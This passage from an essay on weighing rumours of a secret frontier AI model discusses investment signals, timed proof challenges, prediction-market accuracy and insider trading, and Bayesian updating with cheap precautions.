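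A company can provide evidence of a model's abilities while revealing less about how it works by publishing results without the method, as OpenAI did with its 722 mathematical manuscripts. Rowan could do the same. If it is trying to raise money and offers no such results, its silence is stronger evidence against the rumour than the silence of a well-funded laboratory that wants nothing from outsiders.

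### Investments after private access

An investor who risks money on a laboratory after seeing its secret research sends a costly signal, meaning one that would be expensive if the claim were false. The investment is therefore better evidence than a social media post. But even a large investment doesn't require much confidence. An investor who would get back ten times the stake on success and nothing on failure breaks even on average at a 10% chance of success.

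A supplier can justify investing at a lower chance of success than other investors, because some of its money comes back as profit on sales. If a chip company invests $5 billion in Rowan and expects its share to be worth $50 billion if Rowan succeeds, it would normally need a 10% chance of success to break even. But if Rowan spends the money on the supplier's chips, earning the supplier $3 billion in profit, the supplier risks only $2 billion and breaks even at a 4% chance. These figures are invented, but the situation resembles Nvidia's when it invested in SSI.

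Laboratories that have shown no results also often attract investment, which makes an investment in Rowan more likely even if the claim is false. Investors usually bet on what a company will have in several years, so even a sensible, well-informed investment can be poor evidence that Rowan is ahead now. A formal statement to shareholders that it is ahead would be stronger evidence, since a listed company that misleads its investors risks lawsuits.

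### Proofs and other work that outsiders can check

A company can also provide evidence without giving anyone access to its model, for example by publishing a formally verified proof. The proof is stronger evidence of a better model if other models couldn't have produced it. Outsiders can test this by giving the same problem to the best public models with a similar budget. If one of them solves it, the proof is only weak evidence that the secret model is better.

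A timed challenge would be stronger evidence than proofs that the company chose to publish. Outsiders could write 20 new problems, send them all at once, and give the company one hour to return proofs in Lean. People could contribute much less in an hour. Because the outsiders chose the problems, they would also know how many the company failed to prove. The company would not have to reveal its weights or method.

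This kind of test works best where answers are hard to find but easy to check. It is harder to design one for managing a project or choosing a research question, because no program can mark the answers.

### Prediction markets on model releases

In a prediction market, traders bet on whether something will happen by a deadline. A contract that pays $1 if it happens costs about 58 cents when traders think the chance is 58%. Around 24 March 2026, prices listed by PredictMarketCap implied a 58% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5.5 by the end of April and an 89.3% chance that it would do so by the end of June. Dividing 58 by 89.3 gives a 65% chance that the release would come by the end of April if it came by the end of June.

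Those prices contained almost no specific information about the date. If the release were equally likely each day, and 89.3% likely over the whole 98 days, its chance within the first 37 would be

1 − (1 − 0.893)^(37/98) = 57%,

one point below the market's figure. Traders strongly expected the model, but their prices looked much as they would if they had no idea when it would come.

Other markets show the same weakness. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) analysed 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket, a prediction market. It compared contracts on the same event with different deadlines and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices on geopolitical conflicts concerned timing. One day before the first report of an event, prices were at least 50% for only 56% of the 208 unscheduled events studied. They were on the right side of 50% for all 51 scheduled central-bank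 decisions. A model release lies between these cases, because the company knows the planned date but the public usually doesn't.

Simple accuracy figures overstate how well prediction markets forecast. Polymarket reported being right 90.4% of the time a month ahead, but 74% of its yes-or-no contracts end in No, so low prices usually count as right. Market prices in March 2026 put the chance of release at 4.9% for DeepSeek V4 by the end of that month, 21.5% for Claude 5 by the end of April and 21% for GPT-6 by the end of June. None of these models was released by its date. The prices were sensible, but they don't show that traders can spot a surprise release.

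Very low prices need a further correction. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades and found that, more than a month before the outcome, markets tend to make unlikely events look too likely. He fits the equation

logit(P) = a + b·logit(p),

where p is the price, P is how often such events happen, and logit means the logarithm of the odds. With his average b of 1.32 for these distant outcomes and a set to zero, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a real chance of about 5%. Le doesn't estimate b for technology markets, so the size of the correction for model releases is uncertain.

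Forecasting sites without cash bets also have a mixed record on AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis that found Metaculus scored worse on some AI questions than on its questions in general. In response to a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance, Metaculus pointed to their Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The forecasts on those questions were therefore better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

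Some prediction-market traders may know the outcome in advance. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a *Wired* report summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the right outcome. A flag does not prove insider trading, but *ForesightFlow* (2026) also lists several OpenAI launches among its examples of informed trading.

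In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that a Google software engineer made about $1.2 million on Polymarket using the company's confidential data. A sudden rise in the price of a release contract may therefore reflect inside information. It may also come from someone who bought at a low price and spread a rumour in the hope of selling at a higher one. After controlling for current prices, Fan and colleagues found that no group of accounts trading Polymarket's geopolitical contracts helped predict an event within days.

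Prediction markets on which company has the best AI can't show that a secret system exists. According to DeFi Rate, the contracts on the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi settle according to a public leaderboard at a fixed hour. If Rowan had the best model and never submitted it, a bet on Rowan would lose. Most trading on Kalshi is also on other subjects, with sports making up roughly 90% of its volume, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026).

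### Does it exist, is it better, and is it new?

The post about Rowan combines three claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others:

| Claim | Good evidence | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Its name in a company's own systems, or confirmation by the company | A video that any model could have made |
| It is better than public models | Independent tests, or new problems solved under a time limit | A leaked name, or a large investment |
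| It has a new architecture | Its weights, or a paper that others can reproduce | A high score, or a very long context window |

Suppose there is a 90% chance that Rowan has an unreleased model. If it has one, there is a 20% chance that the model beats the frontier, and if the model does, there is a 10% chance that it isn't a transformer. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.8%. If Rowan confirms that the model exists, this rises to only 2%. If independent tests then show that the model beats the frontier, it rises to only 10%.

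Outsiders with access could test for some kinds of architecture by timing the model on increasingly long texts, because full attention takes more time per token as the text grows and a pure state-space model doesn't. But hybrids and better software can hide much of the difference, and the company controls how fast its service answers. If the time per token stayed flat, that would be a good reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use full attention.

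### Turning a belief into a forecast

A 9% chance that Rowan is ahead should change a forecast mainly at its upper end. Suppose that the trend predicts a best score of 181 on the ECI in six months' time, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the rumour is true, assume that Rowan will release its system by then and that this moves the expected score to 195, a jump about as large as the one that reasoning models brought. Combining the two possibilities gives:

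| | Before the post | After the post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rumour is true | 2% | 9% |
| Median forecast | 181.1 | 181.5 |
| Chance of a score above 190 | 3% | 9% |

The post moves the median by less than half a point, or about 11 days of progress at the recent rate. Replacing the trend with 195 would most likely put the forecast off by a year of progress. But the post also triples the chance of an extreme score, so ignoring it would mean underestimating the risk of a surprise.

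Forecasters should also write down in advance what would change their minds, with a date and a source. For Rowan, the test might be whether a named independent evaluator publishes a score above the frontier within six months. Suppose the chance of such a score is 60% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, since a result can be mistaken or misleading. A positive result would then raise the probability of the claim from 9% to 55%, and the absence of one would lower it to 4%. A positive result has only a 10% chance of appearing, so the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the present 9%.

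That balance rules out the common habit of treating a confirmation as proof and a denial as a cover-up, which makes a person more certain whatever happens. A refusal to comment is especially easy to overread. In 46% of the merger rumours, the target company declined to comment, although most of the rumours didn't come true.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

One objection to relying on public evidence is that it arrives late. Developers are known to have kept finished models internal for as long as seven months. Seven months of progress at twice the documented rate would add about 16 ECI points. If Rowan's system is real and dangerous, people who wait for an independent score may learn about it only after somebody has used it.

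However, they don't have to believe the rumour to prepare for it. A precaution is worth taking when the loss it prevents, multiplied by the chance that it is needed, exceeds its cost. Suppose a hospital could spend $200,000 updating its software, and this would save it $5 million if Rowan's system reached attackers. The break-even chance is 4%, so the original 2% wouldn't justify the work, but 9% does. A $2 million precaution against the same loss would need a 40% chance, so the hospital should wait for better evidence before buying it.

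This reasoning can go wrong when the imagined loss is enormous, because almost any rumour then seems to justify almost any expense. The probability still has to come from the evidence, and the same money might prevent more harm elsewhere. The safest choices are cheap, easy to reverse and useful even if the rumour is false. Updating the hospital's software is useful either way, because public models can already build working attacks.
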